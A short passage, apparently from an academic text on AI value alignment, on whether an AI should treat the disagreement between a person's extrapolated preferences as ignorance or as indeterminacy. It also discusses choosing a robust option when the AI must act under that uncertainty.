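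The drawbacks therefore depend on the case. When evidence is easy to gather, gathering it doesn't influence the person, and her extrapolations share a scale, an AI has good reason to begin by treating the spread as ignorance. The search may find an answer, and if it doesn't, the lasting disagreement is some evidence of indeterminacy. The AI has less reason to continue when further rounds of evidence-gathering stop reducing the spread or start to shape what the person thinks. H's extrapolations lack a common scale, so the AI has reason to be cautious from the start, even while it gathers evidence.

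If the AI has to act before it can tell which reading fits, it can look for an option that does reasonably well under both. In the original table, with the two extrapolations equally likely, M is such an option, and the main objection to it rests on two rules, Caprice and Randomize. Builders who aren't convinced of those rules can choose M without deciding which reading is right. When no option like M exists, the choice is harder, and builders have more reason to keep the decision reversible or leave it to the person.
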